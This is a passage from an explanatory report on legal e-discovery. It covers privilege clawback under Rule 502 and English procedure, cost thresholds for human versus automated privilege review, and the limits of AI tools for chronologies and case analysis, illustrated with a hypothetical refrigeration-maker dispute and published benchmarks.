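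Five months earlier, in *De Coster*, the same judge had refused Amazon's request to recover documents released in a similar way. The parties also had a 502(d) clause, but a later protective order invoked Rule 502(b), so Amazon had to prove inadvertence. Favro (2026), in *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, therefore advises lawyers to invoke 502(d) and expressly exclude 502(b). Wilson Aerospace lost its protection because it didn't meet the terms of its protective order, which included providing a privilege log within seven days of the clawback notice.

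Even a well-drafted order may not protect a party that uses the documents itself or objects too late. Chun noted that the FTC did not accuse Amazon of using the documents, for example by citing them in a court filing. Such use might have changed the result. He also let Amazon recover two documents that had come up in depositions (sworn interviews before trial), because its lawyers objected within three and a half hours, before each deposition ended. Amazon might have lost the privilege if they had waited days.

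The order did not protect the documents Amazon had given the FTC during the investigation before the lawsuit. The parties had agreed to treat those documents as produced in the lawsuit "solely as a matter of convenience", and Chun would not read that agreement as applying the order retroactively. Amazon therefore had to rely on Rule 502(b), but it had not argued that the production was inadvertent. Chun refused to reconsider in December, according to *Amazon Still Can't Claw Back FTC Probe Documents* (Koenig, 2025).

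Arena was in a similar position because it produced its documents nine months before prosecutors charged McDermott. It had only a sentence in its cover letter saying that accidental disclosure would not waive privilege. A company answering a regulator before any lawsuit begins should therefore plan on having to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

### What clawback can't undo

When a party claims privilege over a document it has produced, federal procedure requires the recipient to set its copies aside and not use them until the parties or the court resolve the claim. But the supermarket's lawyers can't forget what they have read, and they now know why it matters what the company told its customers. They could still ask the engineer about that in a deposition, because privilege never protected the underlying facts.

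Copies may also have spread. Arena gave its documents to prosecutors, who had to pass them to the person Arena was suing. In the Felman case, the disputed email entered the public record four days before Felman asked for it back. In *De Coster*, the plaintiffs had already relied on the three documents in a motion. A 502(d) order stops people from arguing waiver in American federal and state proceedings, but the rule doesn't extend that protection to foreign courts.

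The most serious fear is subject-matter waiver, in which producing one privileged document forces a party to produce others on the same topic. Under Rule 502(a), a disclosure in a federal case or to a federal agency has this effect only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. The drafting committee wrote that an inadvertent disclosure "can never result in a subject matter waiver". If the maker accidentally produces the engineer's question, it may lose the privilege in that email, but it doesn't have to produce the lawyer's answer. If it deliberately produces a favourable paragraph of the answer to show that it acted on legal advice, it may have to produce the rest.

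A party can still lose privilege over many documents through one careless review, because the same fault may have caused all of them to be disclosed. When Felman later tried to recover 36 more documents, the judge in *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers* refused because she had already found Felman's precautions inadequate. This was not subject-matter waiver, since Felman had produced those documents too.

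### The same mistake in England

English courts focus on what the recipient's lawyer understood, not on how carefully the sender reviewed the documents. Under Civil Procedure Rule 31.20, a party that has inspected a privileged document because of its opponent's mistake may use it only with the court's permission. However, the recipient may initially assume that the disclosure was deliberate. Hill Dickinson, in *It's a lottery! Use of inadvertently disclosed documents in litigation*, explains that the court looks for an obvious mistake, meaning one that the recipient's solicitor noticed before using the document or that a reasonable solicitor would have noticed. Judges treat this as guidance, not a rigid rule.

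HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds privilege waived* (2014) describes a case that the sender lost because the mistake was not obvious. Both sides accepted that the lawyer who reviewed the documents had thought the disclosure was intentional. The Court of Appeal was more forgiving in a 2017 case. Simmons & Simmons's *Mistaken disclosure* reports that the court could help the sender if any solicitor on the receiving side recognised the obvious mistake before anyone used the document, even if the first to read it had not. One judge accepted that such accidents are "bound to happen occasionally" in large electronic disclosures.

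The difference could change the result in a case like Arena's. Arena told the New York court that its documents were privileged on their face, which made it harder to believe that anyone had checked them properly. In England, the same fact could help the sender, because it would suggest that a reasonable solicitor receiving the documents should have seen the mistake.

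## Should routine privilege review be fully automated?

No credible published source appears to argue that AI should decide which documents are privileged without any check by a lawyer. The disagreement is over whether lawyers should sample the AI's decisions or read every document it flags as privileged.

### What people propose

Even companies that sell the software recommend keeping human review. In *Rethink Privilege Review from the Ground Up With Advanced AI* (National Law Review, 2026), the e-discovery company Epiq calls "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, the only viable approach to modern privilege review. Yet Epiq says that privilege decisions still require human review. Reveal, another vendor, also recommends human review over fully automated production decisions. Samantha Walsh of Reed Smith would love to see fully automated privilege logging,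 but a log only describes documents that someone has already decided to withhold.

*When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* comes closest to defending unchecked AI. Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani weigh the cost of reading a document against the expected cost of a mistake. They conclude that reading is generally not worthwhile when very little money is at stake, but that a party should never let the software run unattended when the stakes are very large.

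Arnold & Porter came closer to the sampling approach in its antitrust case, though its lawyers read more of the documents whose status was unclear. LinkedIn went further in a case that DLA Piper (2026) describes. It let AI make the final decisions while people checked samples from each category, but those decisions were about responsiveness, not privilege.

Reed Smith's lawyers want AI to find likely privileged documents and lawyers to make the decisions. WilmerHale's *Protecting Legal Professional Privilege in the Age of AI*, on the law of England and Wales, is stricter. It says nobody should use or disclose any AI output until a qualified lawyer has reviewed and approved it.

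Having lawyers read every document the AI flags mainly prevents a party from withholding too much. A privileged document usually gets disclosed by mistake because the AI failed to flag it, so this review would miss it. Suppose the AI flags 20,000 documents and clears 200,000 for production. At an illustrative $1.50 a document, lawyers could read the flagged ones for $30,000 and release those that aren't privileged. To find privileged documents among the other 200,000, they would have to sample them or spend another $300,000 reading them all.

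### The case for automation

Supporters of automation point out that lawyers make mistakes too. In the Enron test collection, two reviewers disagreed about privilege in 76 of 730 email families. Oard and colleagues also cite research in which reviewers judged the same document differently depending on whether it appeared among many or few positive examples. Human review is therefore an imperfect standard, but these findings don't show that AI makes fewer mistakes. The pattern of mistakes may also differ, because reviewers can misjudge scattered documents, while a faulty instruction to software affects every similar document, as happened with Arena's filter in *McDermott*.

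The cost argument is stronger. At the Legalweek panel that ComplexDiscovery covered, Liz Gary of Morgan Lewis described a bank whose legal team had three months to review 10 million emails and attachments. At 50 documents an hour, that would take nearly 400 people working full time. But high costs mainly justify leaving documents unread when they are unlikely to be privileged. In the example above, reading only the flagged documents instead of all 220,000 saves $300,000, while leaving the flagged ones unread as well saves only another $30,000.

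In an example from Oard and colleagues, lawyers could read 50,000 responsive documents for $5 each, or $250,000, and find 99% of the privileged ones. Software would find 80% at almost no cost. They calculate that the software would miss 9,500 more privileged documents than the lawyers, so using lawyers would save money if each missed document cost more than about $26. But this calculation assumes that all 50,000 documents are privileged. If 10% were, the software would miss only 950 more, and the threshold would rise to about $263 per missed document, which makes the case for automation considerably stronger.

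Many privilege decisions are also repetitive. A company may have thousands of emails to its trial lawyers about the lawsuit, and thousands of lunch menus. Oard and colleagues note that software's error rate varies between groups of documents, and that it may be nearly as accurate as people on some. But most of the danger lies outside the easy groups. Epiq's article warns that a language model may classify an internal forward of legal advice correctly one day and wrongly the next. The refrigeration maker's head of production wrote such a message when he passed on the lawyer's answer without mentioning her. The repetition is a reason to automate the groups whose error rate the lawyers have measured, but not the whole review.

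Finally, a party can often recover a privileged document that it produced by mistake, especially if the court has made a Rule 502(d) order. Gary said she wouldn't necessarily choose an AI tool without such an order. But a party can recover a document only if somebody notices the mistake. Decover, a vendor, recounts that Felman learned of its accidental disclosure from its opponent, not from its own checks. Recovering a document also can't undo what the opponent has read, so mistakes are easiest to correct when the privileged documents have little to do with the dispute.

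### The case for having a lawyer read

Some disclosures do permanent damage, for instance if prosecutors read what a manager told his lawyer about a dangerous fault. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing leaks, but a lawyer who recognises 80% of privileged documents would still let one in five through. When a leak would be serious, it makes sense to have lawyers and software each check the documents the other has cleared.

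Privilege also depends on context, which is why WilmerHale expects AI to mislabel some privileged documents. English law adds another difficulty because, for legal advice privilege, a corporate "client" includes only employees whom the company has authorised to seek and receive legal advice. Under that rule, the chief engineer's question to the in-house lawyer might not qualify, and the email itself wouldn't show whether he had that authority.

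A contract reviewer wouldn't know that either. Therese Craparo of Reed Smith accepts that AI tools aren't great at fine distinctions between kinds of privilege, but says people disagree about the same documents too. The need for context is a reason to give difficult documents to a lawyer who knows the company and can see the surrounding messages, but it doesn't show that every human reader will do better than the AI. Epiq claims that agentic tools can follow advice through a long thread, but its article gives no test results.

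The last argument against full automation is that a lawyer must answer for the decision. Some judges require lawyers to certify that they made their privilege claims in good faith, and software can't do that for them. But a lawyer can take responsibility for AI decisions, provided the lawyer understands the process and has seen enough of its results to judge it. A partner who signs for a team of 40 contract reviewers already relies on the instructions, the checks and the corrections, without having read every document.

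### When is a document worth reading?

Lawyers can compare the expected benefit of reading a document with the cost. They should read it if:

probability that it is privileged × loss from disclosing it × chance that the lawyer catches it > cost of reading it

The lowest probability of privilege that justifies reading a document is the cost of reading it divided by both the loss and the catch rate. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a document costs $1.50 and lawyers catch 80% of the privileged documents they read. The two losses below are also illustrative.

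| Loss from disclosing a privileged document | Calculation | Read if the probability of privilege exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1.50 ÷ ($200 × 80%) | about 0.9% |
| $50,000 | $1.50 ÷ ($50,000 × 80%) | about 0.004% |

If the loss is $200, lawyers can leave a document unread when the chance that it is privileged is below about 1 in 107. If the loss is $50,000, the chance must be below about 1 in 27,000. Lawyers might therefore need to read an email in one case but not in another, even if its score is the same.

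*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for data that software extracts from financial documents. That rule assumes data has a fixed chance of being wrong after review, so a review can make reliable data worse. This matters less for leaks, because if the AI clears a privileged document and the lawyer also overlooks the privilege, the document goes out just as it would have without the lawyer.

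### A test on news stories

Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018), in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*, built a complete review method on this reasoning and filed a provisional patent application for it. The method works in four steps:

- Software estimates the probability that each document is responsive and the probability that it is privileged.
- It calculates the expected cost of producing the document, listing it on the privilege log or setting it aside as not responsive, then chooses the cheapest option.
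- Junior lawyers read documents for responsiveness, at $1 each, as long as the expected saving is greater than the cost.
- Senior lawyers do the same for privilege, at $5 each.

Three e-discovery experts each thought of a real case and put a price on every kind of mistake. No public collection had suitable labels for both responsiveness and privilege, so the researchers used 199,328 Reuters news stories. They chose 120 pairs of topics, with one topic in each pair standing in for responsive documents and the other for privileged ones. The table gives two of each expert's prices and the median total costs.

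| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of producing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Price of wrongly logging a document as privileged | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Total cost with the researchers' method | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost with full automation | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost if lawyers read everything | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |

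With the first expert's prices, full automation cost 29% more than the mixed method, even though lawyers using the mixed method never read more than about 10% of the collection for responsiveness or 4% for privilege. With the second expert's prices, full automation cost only 2% more.

The third expert put the highest price on a leak, yet the method had lawyers read nothing, because this expert priced each wrongly withheld document at only $1. The software could avoid a $1,000 leak by withholding anything doubtful, and having a lawyer read a document could not save more than it cost. The cost of full manual review implies that a typical pair of topics had about 9,700 responsive documents. Withholding all of them at $1 each would cost about $9,700, almost the same as the reported total. The "automated review" in this column may therefore have handed over almost no documents.

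The dollar totals don't apply to real cases because the researchers assumed that lawyers never make mistakes and that the software costs nothing to set up or run. The experiment also used news topics, which lack the lawyers, clients and outside recipients that make privilege hard to judge. It is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the prices lawyers choose.

### Withholding too much

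In a real case, the other side would object to a review that withheld every doubtful document, and the court might too. Austin, who writes the eDiscovery Today blog, reported an April 2025 decision in which a court examined 85 documents in private and ordered the party to produce 54 of them (64%). This shows that a judge may reject most of the privilege claims in a disputed group. The 64% figure doesn't apply to privilege claims in general, because judges usually examine only disputed documents.

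The other side sees only the log entry for a withheld document, so it may not notice that a privilege claim is wrong. If it does, it may doubt the rest of the log. Nirav Shah of The Home Depot told the Legalweek panel that winning back lost credibility costs ten times as much as the log would have.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost can also lead to privilege claims that a lawyer couldn't honestly make. Oard and colleagues describe a responsive document with a 30% chance of being privileged. At the first expert's prices, producing it has an expected cost of $180 (30% × $600), while logging it costs $105 (70% × $150). The document would therefore be logged as privileged even though it probably isn't. A lawyer who has to certify the claim in good faith should read the document first.

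*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows, in a medical setting, how to account for both kinds of mistake. If the probabilities are accurate, reviewers make no mistakes and review costs little enough, human review is the cheapest option for cases with mid-range probabilities. Suppose releasing a privileged document costs $200, wrongly withholding a document costs $20 and reading a document costs $1.50. Lawyers would then read documents with a probability of privilege between 0.75% and 92.5%, while the software would release those below this range and withhold those above it.

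If the cost of wrongly withholding a document fell to $1, the middle range would disappear, because withholding would always be cheaper than reading. Teams that want to reduce over-withholding therefore have to assign a realistic cost to it. Lawyers can often correct over-withholding affordably by reading the flagged documents. If half of the 20,000 flagged documents in the earlier example aren't privileged, lawyers can correct up to 10,000 wrong claims for $30,000, or $3 each.

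### Where the rule can mislead

The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which calculates when people should review a machine's decisions, advises checking the probabilities' accuracy before choosing a threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives a formula for how much miscalibrated probabilities worsen decisions. Oard and colleagues suggest that lawyers read small samples of the software's high-, medium- and low-confidence decisions and count the mistakes in each.

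That works for the $200 loss. If lawyers read about 320 random documents from a low-scoring group and none is privileged, they can be 95% confident that the group is below the 0.9% threshold. For the $50,000 loss, they would have to read about 80,000 documents and find none privileged. In a high-stakes case, the rule therefore depends on probabilities so small that lawyers can hardly ever check them.

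The rule also adds up losses as if each leak were separate. In another example from Oard and colleagues, a party has $125,000 at stake and 10,000 privileged documents. Each leak carries a 0.05% risk of forcing a settlement, for an expected loss of $62.50. If every privileged document leaked, the losses would add up to $625,000, five times what the party could lose. The total can also be too low. A court may forgive a few mistakes, but thousands of similar ones may persuade it that the party was careless and has lost the privilege in all of them.

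A rule based on the average loss can also miss the one email that could decide a case. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 privileged documents would be worthless to the other side, but disclosing the last would cost the client $200,000. The average loss is $200, so the rule would leave the $200,000 document unread if the AI gave it a 0.5% chance of being privileged. If the rule used that document's actual loss, it would be worth reading even at a probability of 0.001%.

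Lawyers don't know in advance which email it is, so they still need targeted searches like those described earlier, whatever the AI's scores. Oard and colleagues also suggest reading somewhat further down the list than the calculated stopping point, to allow for unforeseen problems.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of the 200,000 documents that the AI cleared and find none that are privileged. By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the cleared documents, or about 400, could still be privileged. If the lawyers recognise only 80% of privileged documents, the limit rises to about 500. The true number may be much lower.

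Whether that result is good enough depends on the loss from each leak. If each leak cost $200, 400 leaks would cost $80,000. Reading all 200,000 documents would cost $300,000 and prevent at most $64,000 of that loss, so the lawyers can reasonably stop. With a loss of $50,000 per leak, reading everything would pay for itself if the set contained just eight privileged documents. To bring the upper limit down to eight by sampling, lawyers would have to read about 62,000 documents and find none that were privileged, even if they could recognise every privileged document they read.

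Lawyers can do better by looking where the AI is most likely to have missed privileged documents. In this example, perhaps 10,000 of the cleared documents name a lawyer or law firm or contain legal terms. Reading them all would cost $15,000 and could catch many of the privileged documents the AI missed. The lawyers would still need to read a random sample of the other 190,000, because messages that repeat legal advice may contain none of these names or terms.

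### Routine and high-stakes cases

Money is only part of what makes a case high-stakes. The Legalweek panel also mentioned the people and organisations involved, the jurisdiction, the judge and how closely the privileged documents relate to the main allegations. Lawyers should also ask who will receive the documents and whether a court order protects against mistakes.

The refrigeration maker could be involved in both kinds of case. It might sue a haulier for $60,000 over late deliveries, and prosecutors might investigate whether its managers hid a danger from customers.

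| | Haulage dispute | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker could lose | Up to $60,000 and its costs | Large fines, and prison for individual managers |
| What the privileged documents contain | Mostly routine advice about the contract | What managers told lawyers about the danger |
| Who may receive a leaked document | The haulier and its lawyers | Prosecutors, and later perhaps other defendants |
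| Protection against mistakes | A Rule 502(d) order, if the lawyers ask for one | Possibly none before charges |

Suppose the AI in the haulage dispute flags 500 documents and clears 10,000. Having lawyers read the flagged documents and a random sample of 320 cleared ones costs $1,230, compared with $15,750 for reading everything. Skipping this check would save only $1,230 and leave the maker with no evidence from its own files that the tool had worked, which is hard to justify. If the sample contains privileged documents, the lawyers can look for a pattern and read more.

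In the criminal investigation, a lawyer who knows the facts should read every flagged document, everything involving lawyers or people who received their advice, and everything the main managers wrote during the important months. Software can then look for likely privileged documents among those the lawyers cleared, and a random sample can test the rest. WilmerHale notes that UK laws letting authorities demand documents make an exception for privileged material, so a company has good reason to identify it before handing anything over. The firm also warns that investigators may ask for the AI tool's logs and prompts, which can reveal how the lawyers approached the case.

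Even when the stakes are high, lawyers can't always read everything. The bank's lawyers had 10 million emails to review in three months, so they had to leave many decisions to software. A small case can also contain documents that need a lawyer. If the files in the haulage dispute include the in-house lawyer's notes on the compressor fault, a leak could help the supermarket in its much larger lawsuit. The maker's lawyers should read those notes themselves, even though only $60,000 is at stake in the haulage dispute.

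## What can AI do in analysing the substance of a case?

AI tools can suggest key documents, draft chronologies and answer questions about a collection far faster than lawyers can. But the public tests of this work are small and mostly check facts within single documents, so they don't show that a tool can assess what a set of documents means for a case.

A reviewer decides whether a document is responsive by comparing it with a written request. A lawyer judging its importance also has to know the other documents and what each side is trying to prove. Thousands of the refrigeration maker's delivery notes may be responsive but unimportant. Suppose its files also include an invoice for repairing the laboratory oven in March 2022. The invoice doesn't mention compressors, so a reviewer could reasonably mark it not responsive. But if the maker's defence is that a faulty oven spoiled the heat test,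 the invoice may be one of its best documents.

### Key documents and issue codes

Coding by issue means tagging each document with the disputed points it bears on, such as the defect, the maker's knowledge or the supermarket's losses. This is still labelling, so lawyers can test it with a random sample, as they test responsiveness. But they need a separate result for each issue, and an issue that few documents concern requires a larger sample.

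Key documents are harder to define in a prompt. A tool that reads one document at a time can pick out the engineer's email, because eleven failures out of forty look bad even without context, but nothing in the oven invoice alone marks it as important. Lawyers can safely use the AI's suggestions to decide what to read first, but reading only those documents is riskier.

Public accounts of both uses come mainly from firms and vendors. In its Mondaq article, A&O Shearman says Relativity's aiR for Review predicts issues as well as relevance and can extract details such as delivery dates or prices from thousands of contracts, but the firm gives no error rates.

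### How a tool answers a question

A&O Shearman also describes aiR Assist, which lets a lawyer ask "are there any documents suggesting potential bribery?" and returns a short answer with links to documents. The language model behind such a tool usually can't read the whole collection for each question. Keeling said in the undated talk reported by Vanderbilt Law School that doing so was still too expensive for a large repository. Akselrad and Proctor (2026) estimate in *INDRA* that putting 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of industry records through a general-purpose model would still cost millions of dollars.

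Many tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which works in four steps:

1. Software divides the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each one.
2. It converts the lawyer's question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages that match most closely.
3. It gives those passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

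The model works only from the passages the search returns. If 60 passages bear on the question and the search returns 20, the answer rests on at most a third of the evidence, though it may read as if it covered everything.

In INDRA, a research platform for archives of documents that companies disclosed in litigation, the researcher chooses the documents, up to 500,000 tokens at a time, and the model can't fetch any others. The token limit exists because language models often overlook material in the middle of a very long input. The platform marks statements that come from the model's training or interpretation, and a simple script checks every quotation against the document's text.

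Akselrad and Proctor report that, in their own preliminary tests, INDRA made fewer fabricated or wrongly sourced claims than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 5 model with the same documents. But 500,000 tokens is only 1/800,000 of the 400 billion they mention. The researcher can still leave out an important document, or the model can misread one that it quotes correctly.

### Where the answers fail

The search may miss the right passage. Suppose a lawyer asks whether anyone doubted the compressor test, and the best evidence is a message reading "the oven was running 20 degrees hot". The message shares almost no words with the question, and its connection to the compressors is in an earlier email.

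*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) tested search methods on about 10,000 examples drawn from bar exam questions and questions about housing statutes. Good results on general search tests did not seem to carry over well to law. The tests involved finding legal rules rather than evidence, but lawyers looking for evidence face a similar difficulty when it takes some reasoning to see how a passage relates to their question.

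The tool may also cite a document that doesn't support its claim. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which used Canadian case law, at least 20% of the generated claims lacked support in the documents they cited. Invention and misapplication of the law accounted for 40% of these, or about eight in every 100 claims. The rate may differ for company emails.

Some unsupported claims are easy to miss. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, show a summary that refers to a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony gives the $10 million but doesn't say that the policy was life insurance. A lawyer who opens the citation and sees the right number may not check the rest of the claim.

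An AI's answer can also leave out contrary evidence. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that appear in the output, such as a misquotation, from omissions, which don't. He is right that rereading the answer won't reveal an omission, but he slightly overstates the problem when he argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work. A lawyer can also ask the opposite question or search for a particular gap.

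Finally, the answer may depend on several passages. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, a February 2025 comparison of legal AI tools and lawyers, asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she testified. Page 2 of the transcript lists three. On page 14, two lawyers for the company say that they also represent her as chief executive, so the expected answer was five. Only one tool detected this, and the human lawyers answered three.

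Questions that span several documents are harder still. The most demanding one in the same report required 40 details from three credit agreements. The best tool found 61.7% of them and the lawyers found 39.2%. Retrieval errors also compound. If an answer needs three passages and the search has an independent 80% chance of returning each, it will return all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

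### A chronology in which every entry is correct

Lawyers build chronologies to see who knew what, and when. A&O Shearman says that Relativity's aiR for Case Strategy extracts facts from the documents and arranges them in a timeline. Suppose the refrigeration maker's lawyers use such a tool and get this:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Chief engineer reports that 11 of 40 compressors failed a heat test and proposes a new supplier | Email |
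| March 14 | Head of production orders 5,000 more compressors from the existing supplier | Purchase order |
| May 2 | First units leave for the supermarket | Delivery note |

Every date is right and every source supports its entry. The obvious inference is that the maker knew the compressors were faulty and bought more anyway, so its lawyers might advise an expensive settlement.

The chronology lacks an email that a laboratory technician sent to both managers on March 9: "Oven was 20 degrees hot. Fixed it and ran another forty, one failure." With that email, the order of March 14 looks like a reasonable response to a corrected test.

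Whether a check reveals the problem depends on why the email is missing.

| Check | AI read the email but left it out | Email is in the collection but the AI never received it | Nobody collected the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open every citation | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Use software to match quotations and dates to the sources | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the chronology with a list of facts from the same documents | Probably finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
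| Search the whole collection for doubts about the test | May find it | May find it | Misses it |
| Read all messages between the three people from March 3 to 14 | Finds it | Finds it | May show a gap |
| Interview the technician and the managers | May find it | May find it | May find it |

The first two checks are the easiest to automate, but neither can find the missing email, whatever the reason it is missing. A random sample of the unflagged documents will almost never contain one particular email either. The lawyers have to choose an event that matters, in this case the decision to keep buying, and look for everything that could explain it.

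After finding the email, the lawyers would still need to find out who chose the second forty compressors, because the retest proves little if the supplier hand-picked them. The documents may not contain the answer.

### What the tests measured

For its report, Vals AI collected questions, reference answers and lists of expected facts from eight law firms. An outside company hired lawyers of average ability to answer the same questions without AI and without knowing they were in a study. Another AI model then checked whether each answer contained each expected fact. The table shows the share of checks the answers passed.

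| Task | Material | Lawyers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 30 questions, 13 documents, 77 checks | 70.1% | 72.7% to 94.8% |
| Questions about a transcript | 30 questions, 6 transcripts, 54 checks | 53.7% | 64.8% and 77.8% |
| Chronologies | 10 chronologies, each from one document, 118 checks | 80.2% | 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.2% |

The tools did well on questions about a single document. Even the weakest scored slightly higher than the lawyers, who lost marks partly because their answers were short. For example, when asked whether a contract allowed termination for breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach. The difference in speed was much larger, with the lawyers averaging about 39 minutes per answer and three of the four tools taking less than a minute.

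The matching chronology scores of 80.2% are less certain than they look. Vals AI gives a margin of 3.6 points, which is about one standard error for 118 checks. A 95% interval would run from roughly 73% to 87%, even before accounting for the checks coming from only ten documents. The checks tested whether expected facts were present, so a chronology full of trivial entries could still score well.

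Length also mattered, as the three chronologies with the longest source documents were all among the four lowest-scoring. Vals AI acknowledges that a real dispute may require lawyers to draw facts from a much larger and more varied collection of documents. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and one withdrew from the chronology task. At least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The study is from early 2025, so current tools may score higher.

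*LexKairos* (2026) tests more exact skills with dates. Models have to identify how two events relate in time, count the days between them, put four events in order and find events by reference to others. The events come from court judgments, which the paper describes as generally well structured and chronological. A judge has already decided which facts to include, so the test can't show whether a model would choose the right ones from a company's emails.

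Farzi and colleagues built a tool to help lawyers check summaries of depositions, using nine public transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines. A language model lists the facts in the testimony, with page and line numbers. The tool then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and highlights citations that don't support the summary's claims. They describe a prototype and report no accuracy results or trials with lawyers. Nextpoint, a legal technology company where Lewis works, funded the research.

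This kind of list would help if a summary of the technician's testimony left out the oven. But a model also writes the list, so the list may omit the same fact. A list drawn from one transcript also cannot show that an email contradicts the witness.

### Preparing witnesses and testing a theory

A&O Shearman says that AI can write a first draft of a witness outline from extracted facts and find evidence quickly during a deposition. The firm also suggests asking it questions to test assumptions as a theory of the case develops. The maker's lawyers might state their theory that the managers relied on the second test, then ask for every document that contradicts it. A fast tool suits this task because they can ask in twenty different ways and read whatever comes back. If nothing comes back, the search may have failed.

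The evidence for these uses is mostly promotional. An account in the National Law Review describes an investigation in which traditional searches took nearly ten days to produce key findings. A product called TrueLaw AI Narratives later produced a structured narrative from the same documents in minutes. The account says lawyers could trace the conclusions to their sources, but it does not report how much the narrative got wrong or left out.

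Researchers have tested AI more carefully as a practice partner. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces WitnessSim, which plays a witness so lawyers can practise taking depositions. It gives each witness one of ten personality types, such as nervous or combative, and tracks six traits, including composure and knowledge, that change with the pressure of the questions. The team based its simulated witnesses on 300 transcripts from the national opioid litigation.

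Three lawyers compared short stretches of real and simulated testimony without knowing which was which. They could also call a tie or reject both.

| Lawyer | Comparisons | Simulated more plausible | Real more plausible | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 50 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Senior litigator | 49 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

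The third lawyer had an engineering background and had worked on deposition simulators, which Vetticaden and colleagues think helped the lawyer spot signs of AI writing. That is plausible, but three judges are too few to show how many litigators would notice the same signs.

The simulated witnesses' answers depended on questioning technique. Open questions drew answers averaging 176 words, compared with 87 for closed questions. In 93% of the tests with an evasive witness, persistent questioning eventually got a substantive answer. Real witnesses may be harder to control, and the simulated ones' emotions varied less and changed more smoothly over time. The study did not test whether lawyers improved after practising with WitnessSim. The maker's lawyers also can't learn from a simulated head of production what the real one remembers about the oven.

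### Was classification ever the hard part?

Cameron argues that the Redgrave study shows why classification was never the hard part. Every result in the study is a yes-or-no label, yet the same software licence also covers summaries, chronologies and case narratives. He says lawyers rely on these in live cases every day with no comparable research behind them. He sees no clear way to do that research, because there is no answer key to check a chronology against. Citations do not solve this problem. He credits Maura Grossman with the point that a citation shows that the tool used the right document, but not that it interpreted the document correctly.

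Cameron calls this wider use "human AI-assisted review" and wants a separate way to validate it. Legal IT Insider's *From TAR TO HAR Report*, which he wrote in March 2026 after interviewing judges, academics and e-discovery providers, predicts that relying only on the existing checks for TAR will probably lead to a major discovery failure and court sanctions.

However, lawyers can write an answer key for much of a chronology, as the law firms in the Vals AI study did when they listed the facts they expected to see. A firm could do the same in its own case by having two lawyers separately build a chronology of one important month, then counting what the AI left out. Classification is also harder than Cameron implies. The Redgrave expert and the contract reviewers often disagreed about which documents were responsive. An email that the review misses may also never reach the chronology.

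But an answer key contains only the facts that its writers thought important. Vals AI itself says that one of the main difficulties is deciding whether an event is relevant, and that the right level of detail may be subjective. If the lawyers who wrote the key had not seen the technician's email either, the maker's misleading chronology could score 100%. Cameron is therefore right about the inferences lawyers draw from a chronology, but he overstates the difficulty of testing the facts in it.

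Williams raises the related objection that a judgement about one AI output doesn't generalise to others. TAR sorts a fixed set of documents, so lawyers can sample the results and estimate the error rate, whereas a chronology is a single piece of writing. Lawyers could still use an average error rate from many chronologies to plan how much checking to do, but not to determine whether the entry about the heat test is misleading.

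### The judgements lawyers keep

Which documents are relevant depends on the theory of the case. If the maker argues that its managers never learned of the heat test, the technician's email is damaging because both managers received it. If the maker argues that the first test was wrong, the same email is central to the defence. If it argues that the supermarket installed the units badly, installation records matter more than either test. AI can search the collection again under each theory, and may suggest one that the lawyers hadn't considered. The lawyers still have to choose, with the client, which one to put forward.

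How much a document matters also depends on strategy. To use the email, the maker would have to defend the second test and probably put the technician forward for questioning. That may be worthwhile at trial but unwise if the client wants a quick settlement and hopes to keep the supermarket as a customer. Williams notes that the right answer to a legal task can depend on strategic objectives. Clients often haven't written those objectives down in the documents the AI can search.

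Lawyers also have to decide whether to believe a document. Akselrad and Proctor warn that company records may be deliberately misleading, and that some authors wrote with future litigation in mind. They list gullibility among the problems a tool like theirs has to deal with. If the technician wrote the email only after a customer had complained, or at a manager's request, it would be much weaker evidence. A lawyer who has interviewed the technician can judge that better than a model that has only the text.

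The lawyer then has to argue the point in court. A judge may ask why the second test deserves more weight than the first, and the supermarket's lawyers may produce a document that the maker's AI never mentioned. The maker's lawyer can't answer by saying that the AI rated the email as persuasive. For an event as important as the heat test, the lawyer needs to have read the whole exchange, including the messages the AI left out.

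## What do courts and professional rules require of lawyers who use AI review?

No US federal rule forbids AI review, requires a party to ask permission to use it, or sets a minimum recall. The lawyer who signs the response must have made a reasonable inquiry, and the party must follow any review terms it has agreed with its opponent. Some terms only require a party to say that it is using software, while others require it to hand over its prompts and test results.

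### How courts came to accept software review

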